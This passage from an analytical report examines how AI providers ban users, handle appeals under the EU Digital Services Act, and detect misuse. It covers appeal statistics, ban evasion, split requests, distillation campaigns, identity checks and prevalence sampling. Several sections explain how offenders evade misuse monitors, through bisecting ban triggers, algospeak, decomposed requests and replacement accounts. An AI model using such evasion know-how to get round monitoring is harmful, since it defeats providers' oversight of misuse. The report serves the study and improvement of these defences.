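The companies' reports cover different services. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT itself, its search function, the store of customised chatbots, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, but doesn't list developer access. It says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Articles 20 and 21. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai. Its overview doesn't list them, although it mentions blocked web addresses in search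 results and action against accounts. A person banned over a private chat may therefore have a legal right to appeal against one company and not the other, or the companies may at least disagree about whether that right exists.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer queries by searching the web. The designation alone doesn't give someone banned over a private chat a new appeal, because the complaint rights still belong to users of online platforms. The duties for this tier mainly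 concern large-scale risks, audits and researchers' access to data. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission's supervision to answer many of the open questions over the coming months.

### Platform appeal results

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the two years since the Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of all moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. Most appeals are therefore about whether a company applied its own rules correctly, as they would be at an AI provider.

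*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, published on a personal website, analyzes the companies' filings for the second half of 2025 and finds a higher reversal rate. The largest services reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. The rate varies widely between services.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
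| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

On SHEIN, a clothing marketplace, a seller with a removed product may only need to supply a missing document. YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions are good, that its reviewers rarely change their minds, or that many of the complaints are worthless. The last explanation has some support, because YouTube also suspended users 1.5 million times for complaints it considered plainly unfounded. But YouTube decides which complaints are unfounded, so poor review of appeals could produce the same numbers.

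TikTok's figures show how far an overturn rate can be from an error rate. Its reported precision for the same half-year implies that about 2.4% of its automated actions were mistakes, yet it reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints. Suppose TikTok removes a million posts, 24,000 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wronged users complain, and fewer than 1% of the others do, nearly half of the complaints will be justified. The two figures are therefore compatible, though they don't cover exactly the same decisions, because complaints also cover those made by human moderators.

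Few users take their disputes to outside bodies. They submitted just under 15,000 in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided internally. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, offers an explanation that is less damning than this figure suggests. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026.

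| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Platform sent no content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| Centre reviewed the content and overturned the decision | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre reviewed the content and upheld the decision | 1,193 | 12% |

The platforms lost 88% of these cases counting the defaults, but only 59% of those in which the centre could see the content. The 59% figure includes many disputes over posts that a platform had left up, where the centre sided with the person complaining 63% of the time. When a platform had removed the post, the centre overturned the decision 52% of the time.

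Account suspensions are the most similar to bans from AI assistants, but the evidence on them is the weakest. Users sent the centre more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, and more than 5,000 were within its scope. By the end of March, it had received the content it needed for fewer than 150 of these and had overturned 35% of those suspensions. Chance could move that figure by about eight percentage points either way. Selection bias is a bigger worry because the platforms may have found it easier to supply the content in cases they expected to win.

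The centre asks for the last post that led to the suspension. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send the text of the user's profile, which is of little use. An AI provider would have even more trouble supplying evidence. It may have banned somebody because of a pattern across forty conversations, none of which looks bad by itself, or because the account shares a payment card with a known fraudster. An outside reviewer would need the private chats, if the provider still had them, and perhaps information about other users.

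A win by default also doesn't necessarily restore the account. Eder and colleagues report that users who went to User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, got what they wanted 69% of the time against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and less than 7% against Meta's platforms. These figures count cases where the platform either gave in early or carried out the decision. Two of the researchers work for User Rights, which has an interest in platforms obeying it, but differences this large are unlikely to come from how it counts cases.

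AI providers could adopt a simple step from User Rights, which starts a case by sending the user's explanation to the platform and inviting it to reconsider. Platforms corrected themselves at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. Many of those users had presumably already failed with an internal complaint, so a second look with a proper explanation was often enough to change the decision.

### Anthropic's appeal figures

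Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of bans, appeals and overturned bans. The table combines its figures from January (Anthropic, 2026) and July (Anthropic, 2026). The last three rows are calculated from the first three.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1,450,000 | 11,400,000 |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
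| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Overturn rate | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Between late 2025 and 2026, bans grew nearly eightfold and appeals grew at about the same rate. Overturned bans grew about 25-fold, so an appeal became three times as likely to succeed.

Neither 0.37% nor 10.6% is a sound estimate of the share of bans that were wrong. Using the first figure means assuming that everyone who didn't appeal was guilty, and using the second means assuming that people who appeal are typical of everyone who gets banned.

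Let *B* be the number of bans, *w* the share that are wrongful, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed. Assume for the moment that Anthropic never restores an account it was right to ban. Then:

overturned bans = *B* × *w* × *a* × *s*

Anthropic discloses *B* and the number of overturned bans, which leaves three unknowns. The next table shows how many wrongful bans there would be in the first half of 2026 for some invented values of *a* and *s*.

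| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 1,680,000 | 14.7% |

All four rows fit the published figures. The last two are plausible because many people who lose a free account would rather open another or try a different assistant than fill in an appeal form. Someone who paid for a year in advance has much more reason to appeal.

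The total also combines bans for misuse with bans for breaking Anthropic's terms of service and for using Claude from unsupported countries. Many of the accounts are probably fake, since one operator can open thousands. Suppose 10 million of the 11.4 million belonged to automated networks that never appeal. Of the other 1.4 million users, 28% would have appealed and 3% would have had their accounts restored, eight times the share in the table. A provider that caught another 10 million fake accounts would appear to treat its human users better, even though its treatment of them hadn't changed.

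The two rates are also hard to compare because some of the appeals and overturned bans that Anthropic counts in a half-year may concern earlier bans. Its support page warns of slow replies because of a recent launch and an increase in email. If Anthropic decided 10,000 of the successful appeals from late 2025 only after New Year, moving them back would raise the overturn rate for late 2025 to 22.5% and lower the rate for early 2026 to 8%, turning the apparent rise into a fall. There is no evidence that the backlog was this large, but the example shows that the order of the two rates depends on how many appeals carried over, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed.

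Even if the rise is real, it could have several causes. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, which would be bad for users. Its reviewers may instead have become more careful, or more willing to give people a second chance, which would be good for users but would also raise the overturn rate. A few large faults could also have produced thousands of easy reversals, if Anthropic counts those as appeals.

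For the same reason, Anthropic's 10.6% is hard to compare with the 39% at the large platforms. Most platform complaints concern a post or a product, which a reviewer can check against a rule in a minute. An account ban at an AI company may follow from hundreds of messages, and the user may not know which ones led to the ban.

Anthropic could fairly easily get a better measurement of wrongful bans by randomly selecting 1,000 bans of accounts that appeared to belong to real people and having reviewers who didn't make the original decisions check them. If 3% were wrong, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. The company could publish the results by reason for the ban, since wrongly guessing a user's country is a different failure from wrongly accusing someone of building malware. Reviewers who saw only the original evidence could repeat the original mistakes, so Anthropic would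 also need to invite some of the banned users to explain themselves.

The volume of appeals doesn't seem high enough to excuse poor review. There were about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each reviewer handled 36 cases a day, as in the earlier staffing example, 61 reviewers on duty every day could read them all.

### Fair procedure and later behaviour

An explanation is also supposed to stop people from breaking the rule again. The best-known evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators choose whether to explain a removal. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed a sample of 32 million posts. Users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from bots, which is encouraging for a company that bans millions of accounts.

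This study was observational. Moderators may explain their decisions more often to people who seem well-meaning, and those people might have behaved better anyway. The statistical models can account for only some of these differences.

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of having a post removed. Over a third didn't understand why it was removed, and only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation or read the community's rules were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

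The psychologist Tom Tyler has long argued that people obey the law largely because they think the authorities treat them fairly. Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to Facebook in *Social Media Governance*. They found that among users whose posts Facebook had removed, those who thought the process was fair were less likely to break the rules again. Perceived fairness may not be the cause, because people who intend to keep posting abuse may also be more inclined to call the moderators unfair.

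Offering an appeal may do little by itself to improve users' opinions of a moderation decision. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes an online experiment that compared several appeal designs with no appeal at all. None of the designs made people see the automated decision as fairer or more trustworthy, or the company as more accountable, and none gave them a greater sense of control. Many participants used their appeals to object to automated moderation in general or to its inconsistency. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show that appeals fail to correct mistakes. An appeal that restores a user's account helps him even if he still distrusts the company.

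These findings should transfer best to people who didn't know the rules. A security hobbyist who learns that a provider permits work on his own devices but not on other people's can change what he asks. The findings are probably of little relevance to a fraud ring, which knows that fraud is against the rules. The studies also mostly concern removed posts, where the user stays on the platform and can do better next time. A permanently banned user doesn't get that chance, so the educational argument supports explaining warnings rather than permanent bans.

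### The case against detailed explanations

An offender can learn something about the monitor from every explanation. If a notice reveals that a payment card linked two accounts, the offender will use a new card next time. If it quotes the sentence that set off a classifier, the offender can rewrite it. Providers also worry that other people could collect the notices banned users post online and learn from them.

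Vague notices protect less than one might expect, though the worry behind them is reasonable. Suppose a spammer knows that exactly one of 16 habits got his account banned. If the notice names the habit, he needs only one ban to learn it. If it doesn't, he can open a new account that uses half of the habits, see whether it gets banned, and then split whichever half contains the habit he is looking for. He will find it in four rounds. Real monitors combine many signals, so he would need more rounds in practice. The extra accounts and time he needs help the provider somewhat, but not much if accounts are cheap. Vague notices do more harm to an honest user, who has one account and no wish to run experiments.

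An attacker can learn more from a visible block than from a ban notice. A block shows immediately that a particular request failed, so the attacker can try another wording, whereas a ban may come days later and cover hundreds of messages. Anthropic already tells users when a classifier has moved them to a weaker model. If that disclosure is acceptable despite what it tells attackers, it is hard to justify refusing to tell banned customers which rule they broke.

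The dispute arises partly because people have different amounts of detail in mind. A notice could identify the rule, the approximate date, the kind of conduct, and whether a person reviewed the case, without disclosing a score, a threshold or the exact signal. The words "Cyber Abuse" explained little, but they were enough for @log4j to work out that the television was probably the problem and say so. Belo's employees couldn't have done this with the message they got.

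Providers can safely explain bans in more detail to some users than to others. A provider takes little risk in explaining a ban to a customer whose identity it has checked and who has paid for two years, because that person can't easily come back as somebody else. It takes more risk with an account that is three days old and resembles 400 others. The Digital Services Act makes a similar distinction with its exception for high-volume spam. Offenders could get the fuller explanations by buying or stealing old accounts, and innocent new users would get worse ones.

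For the remaining cases, the provider could show the full evidence to an outside reviewer. A dispute body could check whether the shared payment card really links the accounts, and tell the user only whether the evidence was good enough. The user would have to trust the reviewer and let a stranger read their conversations. Some would refuse, particularly those banned over something they had told nobody else. The arrangement would also fail if providers sent no evidence, as most platforms have done with Appeals Centre Europe in disputes over suspended accounts.

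## Evasion and repeat offenders

When a provider blocks a request or bans an account, the person behind it learns that the provider detected something they did. Some people give up, and others change their methods. A monitor's recall therefore tends to fall after a provider starts using it, even if the software stays the same.

Suppose that 1,000 people misuse an assistant, and the provider bans the 800 that its classifier catches. Half of those 800 give up. The other 400 come back and behave differently enough that the classifier now catches only 120 of them. It also still misses the 200 people it missed the first time, who carry on as before. That leaves 600 people misusing the assistant, 40% fewer than before, but the provider now bans 85% fewer. The classifier's recall has fallen from 80% to 20%, yet a provider that judged by the number of bans would think that misuse had nearly disappeared.

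Recall measured on a fixed set of test prompts doesn't include the decline that occurs as offenders adapt. Red-teaming partly addresses this because testers change their approach after each failure, but they usually stop after a few weeks or months, while offenders can continue for longer.

### Altered content

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. According to the company's account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live and about 4,000 before Facebook removed it. Facebook said it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload in the first 24 hours and removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared.

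Facebook relied on hash matching, which can recognise copies that look slightly different from the original but struggled with copies that had changed more. Some people kept editing the video to defeat the matching, but many others altered it unintentionally, for instance by filming a television screen. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began to match the soundtrack as well as the picture.

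These figures imply that Facebook stopped about 80% of the copies before anybody could see them. The true share must be lower, because the total leaves out copies that Facebook didn't find that day. Facebook later put its removals at 4.5 million items, and copies were still on the site a year after the attack, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*.

Companies can save each other some of this work by sharing hashes. Facebook shared the 800 versions with other companies through a common database (Sonderby, *Update on New Zealand*, 2019). The database belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, and by 2024 it held 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts (GIFCT, *Annual and Transparency Report 2024*, 2025). Anthropic joined the forum in 2025, along with TikTok, Roblox and four other companies (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026).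 An AI provider can check uploaded files against a list like this, but the list is of little help with most misuse of an assistant, which consists of newly written text.

Facebook's classifiers had also missed the original broadcast. Rosen explained that such videos are rare, so the company had few examples to train on. If the classifiers had flagged thousands of live-streamed video games, reviewers might have missed a real attack among them. When AI providers look for rare harms in conversations, they also have few training examples and risk missing real cases among false positives.

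People alter words as well as videos to evade moderation. Many TikTok users write "seggs" for "sex", a practice known as algospeak, because they believe the correct spelling will get a video removed or hidden. One creator quoted in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* adopted algospeak after TikTok flagged videos on subjects she considered essential to people's health. Daniel Klug, a researcher who co-wrote an early study of algospeak, said in the same article that the platform soon starts detecting a new spelling and people then move on to another.

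Many of the people who do this say they have broken no rule. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) surveyed 627 British users who had posted on TikTok. Users from marginalised groups often felt that TikTok had removed or suppressed content that its guidelines allowed. The survey can't show how often they were right. It offered low view counts as a possible sign of suppression, but a video may also get few views because it doesn't interest people. *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023) reports that the habit has spread to videos that TikTok was unlikely to remove, where people use it to be funny or to show their politics.

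This makes a coded word poor evidence of bad intent. If sex educators, comedians and sellers of illegal goods all use the same spelling, a classifier that learns to flag it will mostly flag the educators and comedians.

On a platform, anyone who wants to reach a large audience can disguise a message only so far before readers stop understanding it. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) reworded 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways and to five degrees, then gave the resulting 700 versions to seven language models. In general, heavier rewording made a statement harder to detect as false and also harder to understand. The models stood in for human readers, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much rewording would confuse people.

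In a chat, only the assistant has to understand the message. That probably gives the user more room to disguise it, because a language model can follow text that would baffle most people. A good countermeasure is for the provider to use a monitor that understands as much as the assistant does, or one that works from the assistant's internal representation of the text, as Anthropic's and Google's probes do.

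### Split requests

A split request divides a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, so there may be no single message that a classifier should flag. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that detectors that checked one prompt at a time tended to miss such requests, while monitors that kept a memory of earlier prompts showed promise.

Remembering a user's earlier questions helps a monitor because weak evidence adds up. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and that attackers are three times as likely as other users to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the chance that the user is an attacker to 3 in 100,000, and a monitor without memory never gets past that figure, however many questions the user asks. A monitor with memory can combine them. If each question is independent evidence, five raise the chance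 to about 1 in 400, and ten raise it to 37%.

Like repeated flags, the pieces of evidence are rarely independent, because someone who teaches computer security may ask all ten questions for the same innocent reason.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how well monitors handle split requests given to an AI agent. The benchmark, from October 2026, contains about 6,200 transcripts of an agent working with a user and with tools such as email. In the harmful transcripts with split requests, the user divided the task into 3 to 13 parts. Other transcripts were harmless, mixed harmful steps with unrelated ones, or ended with the agent refusing.

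The researchers tried 17 monitor settings. Some monitors read only the agent's latest message, and others read the whole conversation so far. Some judged what the user seemed to want, and others judged what the agent was doing. The table shows how four of these settings performed on split requests, with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts.

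| What the monitor read and judged | Overall score (AUC) | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, judging the overall aim | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another step had picked out of the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

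The overall score, called AUC, is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't measure when the monitor raised the alarm, so Pramod and colleagues also marked a "harm window" in each transcript, from when the agent first commits to doing something harmful until it carries out the user's overall goal. A monitor's first flag counted as well timed only if it fell inside this window. Even with the best setting, this happened in only half of the harmful transcripts.

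Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. Monitors often reacted to preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one of 21 early flags the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had happened yet.

An early flag can still be useful to a provider that wants to prevent harm, since it would usually rather stop a task too soon than too late. Yet the measure gives no credit for a flag raised even one message before the window opens. When the researchers allowed a margin of four messages, the share of well-timed flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points in the settings they rechecked. But early flags are hard to act on. A reviewer may find only innocent-looking steps and dismiss the flag, and a provider can hardly ban someone for a request they haven't made yet.

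The 10% false-positive allowance is a bigger problem. If 100 in every million conversations were harmful, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. The benchmark is useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't show that any of them could run on a provider's real traffic.

The monitors also did badly when the agent refused. The researchers made copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent declined the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these copies, although the user would get nothing. Monitors that judged the overall aim usually scored the refusal itself at least 8 out of 10 for suspicion.

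Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent never did any harm. I think that is right for a monitor meant to interrupt the agent, since there was nothing to interrupt. It is less clearly right for a monitor meant to find users who attempt misuse, because the user did make the request. A provider that uses the same flags for both purposes could ban people over requests that its model had already handled correctly.

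The results have other limits. One model wrote all the agents' messages and invented the tools' replies, and other models marked where the harm began. When two models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. Nobody in the benchmark changed tactics after being flagged, so determined offenders would probably evade detection more often than in these tests.

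Reading the whole conversation also takes more compute. In a conversation of 70 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads everything after each new message reads 2,485 messages in total, about 35 times as many as one that reads each message once.

Keeping a history of users' behavior also reduces their privacy. A provider doesn't know in advance whose early questions will matter, so it has to keep something about everyone. Deleting the text and keeping only scores or short summaries would expose less, but a note that somebody asked three times about poisons is still sensitive, and without the text neither the user nor a reviewer could check whether it was fair. Keeping records longer helps catch offenders who spread their requests over time, but it also means that an old misunderstanding can count against a user for longer.

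Keeping a long history of activity helps only if the provider can link that activity together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor's value depends on how much of the relevant history it can observe.

### Replacement accounts

A provider loses an account's history if the user opens another account and the provider fails to connect the two, as happened with the attacker at Tumbler Ridge. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) examines 8,551 cases on Wikipedia in which a banned user returned with a new account that moderators also banned.

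The median gap between the ban and the new account was just under five days. Replacement accounts lasted a median of three and a half days, compared with 18 days for the originals, perhaps because moderators already knew what to look for. But 31.8% of the replacements lasted longer than the account they replaced.

Niverthi and colleagues then trained simple statistical models to help moderators at three points. The models used the timing of edits, the pages edited and writing style, but not IP addresses or other personal details.

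| Task | Information available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a banned user will come back | The banned account's history | AUC 0.78 |
| Tell a returning user from an ordinary newcomer | The new account's first three edits | AUC 0.85 |
| Find which banned account a returning user had before | The new account's history | MRR 0.97 |

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how high the right account appears in a ranked list of suspects. It is 1 if the right account always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, so a score of 0.97 means that the model nearly always ranked the right account first.

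The matching result is impressive, but it depends on moderators already knowing that the new account belongs to a returning user. Identifying returning users among ordinary newcomers is harder. The test had about 57 ordinary newcomers for every returning user, and a real website has far more, so a classifier with an AUC of 0.85 would produce many false alarms. The study also includes only people whom Wikipedia caught twice. Users whose return went unnoticed may behave differently, and there may be many of them. Niverthi and colleagues cite figures from Reddit which suggest that its moderators identify only 10% of people who evade bans.

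AI providers have some advantages over Wikipedia, since they usually hold payment and device details. Many users also return to the same project, as a vandal returns to the same article. But Wikipedia's edits are public. To match people by subject and writing style, an AI provider would have to compare new customers' private conversations with those of banned users, and almost all of the new customers would have nothing to do with any ban.

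### Mass accounts for copying models

Some operators expect bans and open thousands of accounts in advance. The best-documented cases involve distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids outsiders from doing it with Claude.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

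A single request in these campaigns could look like any other request for data analysis. Anthropic noticed very similar prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. It used shared payment methods, coordinated timing and technical details of the requests to work out who was behind the campaigns.

By September, Anthropic had reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies since its February announcement. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the total it had reported for all three companies in February. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

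Part of this growth may reflect better detection. Anthropic also has an incentive to report it, because it competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for restricting chip exports to China. Still, the basic pattern is believable, since a company that can afford to train a large model can afford a few thousand accounts.

Bans alone don't work here because banned accounts can be inexpensive to replace. In the February figures, each account produced about 670 exchanges on average. As a rough estimate, if an account cost $5 to set up, 24,000 of them would cost $120,000, or less than a cent for each exchange. If Anthropic caught accounts ten times as fast, the copiers would need ten times as many accounts, which would cost $1.2 million. That would hurt a small reseller but might not stop a large company.

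Anthropic has therefore started to look for the organisation behind a group of accounts instead of banning them one at a time. It has also made copied material less useful as training data by having Claude give a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version. This works even against accounts that Anthropic never finds, though honest customers also see only the summary.

### Identity checks and the people they exclude

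A provider can make replacement accounts harder to create by checking whether accounts share details that are less easily changed than an email address, such as a payment card, phone number or computer. A match does not prove that two accounts belong to one person, since families share tablets and students share laboratory computers.

A provider can settle some of these cases by asking for identification. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may have to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie. Another company, Persona, runs the check, which usually takes less than five minutes. Anthropic refuses photocopies, digital licences, student cards and temporary paper documents. These exclusions make forgery harder but shut out people whose only identification is a digital licence or a temporary document issued while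 they wait for a replacement card.

Anthropic has given somewhat different descriptions of the purpose of its identity checks. In June 2026, a spokesperson said the checks would apply to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). In September, Anthropic wrote that it can require verification when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. Under either description, someone flagged by mistake may have to choose between handing over a face scan and losing the account.

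Identity checks may also exclude people with valid documents. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that users complained on several social media sites in October 2026 that Anthropic had banned them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the check tested the wrong thing, because Anthropic restricts where people use Claude, and a passport shows citizenship. Such a rule would most affect Russians who have left Russia.

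Other people have documents but good reasons not to show them. Niverthi and colleagues note that Wikipedia doesn't ask contributors for personal details, partly because exposure could endanger some of them. Exposure could also endanger a dissident or somebody hiding from a violent partner, and they may tell an assistant much more than they would write in an encyclopedia.

The loss of honest users is a strong argument for checking only suspicious accounts. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 4,000 are offenders, and half of the offenders are among 10,000 accounts that the provider has flagged. A check removes 95% of offenders, and 10% of honest users can't or won't complete it. Checking the flagged accounts would remove 1,900 offenders and 800 honest users. Checking everybody would remove another 1,900 offenders, but also another 98,800 honest users, or 52 for each additional offender.

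The real figure for offenders is probably well below 95% for organised groups. The resellers that serve the copying campaigns already use false identities and stolen cards, and may also be able to buy verified accounts. Identity checks are more likely to stop a lone offender who can only use their own face and passport.

### Moving to other tools

Some people think much of this effort is pointless because a determined offender can switch to an open-weight model on a private machine, and they are partly right. Chinese operators in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi used local models after ChatGPT refused to help, and the surveillance system in Mali could run without Claude.

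A fraudster who wants a polite letter in good English loses little by switching to a weaker model, but for other tasks the switch matters more. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* built its test from questions that strong models refused and that weaker models without safeguards found difficult, so in 2025 an offender would still have wanted the better model for some dangerous questions. Open-weight models have improved since, and a particular question may not remain too difficult for them for long.

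The copying campaigns are also evidence that misusers can't easily switch to another model. Alibaba and DeepSeek make capable models themselves, yet they still used thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach Claude. Copying is a special case, though, because a copier, unlike a spammer, needs a model better than its own.

Offenders who do move may choose another commercial model. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's best model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The safeguards on Fable worked, but some of their benefit was lost because Anthropic protected its older model less well. Anthropic could still observe what Zhipu did on Opus 4.6, which it couldn't have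 done with a model on Zhipu's own machines.

Bans seem to deter many people on social media. According to Niverthi and colleagues' summary of earlier research, bans make a large share of users leave a platform, while a smaller number evade them. People banned from Twitter for toxic behaviour became more active after moving to Gab, a smaller network, but lost their audience.

This evidence probably overstates how well bans work for AI assistants. A person banned from Twitter loses their followers, but someone banned from ChatGPT can target the same victims with another model, losing only their stored conversations, some convenience and perhaps some quality. But running a powerful model at home takes skill and expensive equipment, and a person acting on impulse or out of curiosity may not bother.

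I therefore think the objection is right about patient, skilled people whose work doesn't need the best model, and unproven for everyone else. Providers haven't published the figures that would settle it. Only about 3.5% of Anthropic's bans lead to an appeal, which could mean that most banned users give up or that most open another account. Anthropic could estimate part of the answer by counting the banned users it later links to a new account, but it couldn't distinguish people who stopped from people who switched to a model on their own computer.

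## Harms likely to be caught and harms likely to be missed

A provider's records show the misuse it flagged, but the misuse it never flagged is mixed in with ordinary conversations. Somebody has to search for that misuse separately to find out which harms monitoring catches. There are four ways to do this: random samples of conversations, planted tests, outside audits, and reviews of crimes that police later trace to a chat.

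### Random samples

Platforms mostly use random samples. Facebook (2019) describes how the company, now called Meta, samples content that people have seen and labels how much of it breaks the rules. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Meta calls the result prevalence, meaning the share of views, rather than the share of posts, that involve content that breaks the rules. The figure includes posts that nobody detected or reported.

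Platforms look better when measured by the share of removed posts that software found before any user complained. For hate speech, this share rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this measure "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 hateful posts and removes 100, 97 of which its software found first. It can report a rate of 97% despite removing only 10% of the hateful posts.

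YouTube publishes an estimate similar to Meta's, called the violative view rate, which excludes spam. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) reports a rate of 0.18%, give or take 0.01 percentage points, for the first quarter of 2021. YouTube reaches this precision by having people check thousands of views a day. It also groups videos by a classifier's estimate of their risk, samples the riskier groups more heavily, and weights the results so that the uneven sampling doesn't skew the overall estimate.

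This sorting would also help an AI provider find misuse that looks slightly suspicious, but it would reveal little about misuse that looks ordinary. Suppose that 100 million conversations contain 10,000 cases of misuse that the monitor missed. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about one. If a classifier that needs little compute ranks 9,000 of the cases in the riskiest 1% of traffic, the provider can draw 5,000 conversations from that 1% and expect to find 45. It draws the other 5,000 from the remaining 99 million conversations and will probably find nothing. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with as many as 59,000 cases in that part of the traffic.

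Labelling used to be the main expense of measuring prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest now has a language model label its samples every day, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review and with accuracy within about 3% of the human reviewers'. Pinterest's estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a platform that counted reports alone would have had a poor idea of what users were seeing. Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence.

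A model could label private conversations without any employee reading most of them. The difficulty is that even a very good labeller makes too many mistakes when misuse is rare. If *p* is the true prevalence, *r* the labeller's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of conversations it labels as misuse is

*m* = *pr* + *f*(1 − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives the correction that Dobi and colleagues include:

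*p* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Suppose a labeller has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the company believes the false-positive rate is 0.09%. If 1% of conversations are misuse, the company's corrected estimate is 1.01%, which is close enough. If 10 in a million are misuse, the estimate is 121 in a million, twelve times too high. If the company instead believes the false-positive rate is 0.11%, its estimate for this rarer misuse is below zero. Having people check everything the model labels as misuse, about 1,000 conversations in every million, would remove most of the error, but they would be reading private chats, nearly all of them innocent.

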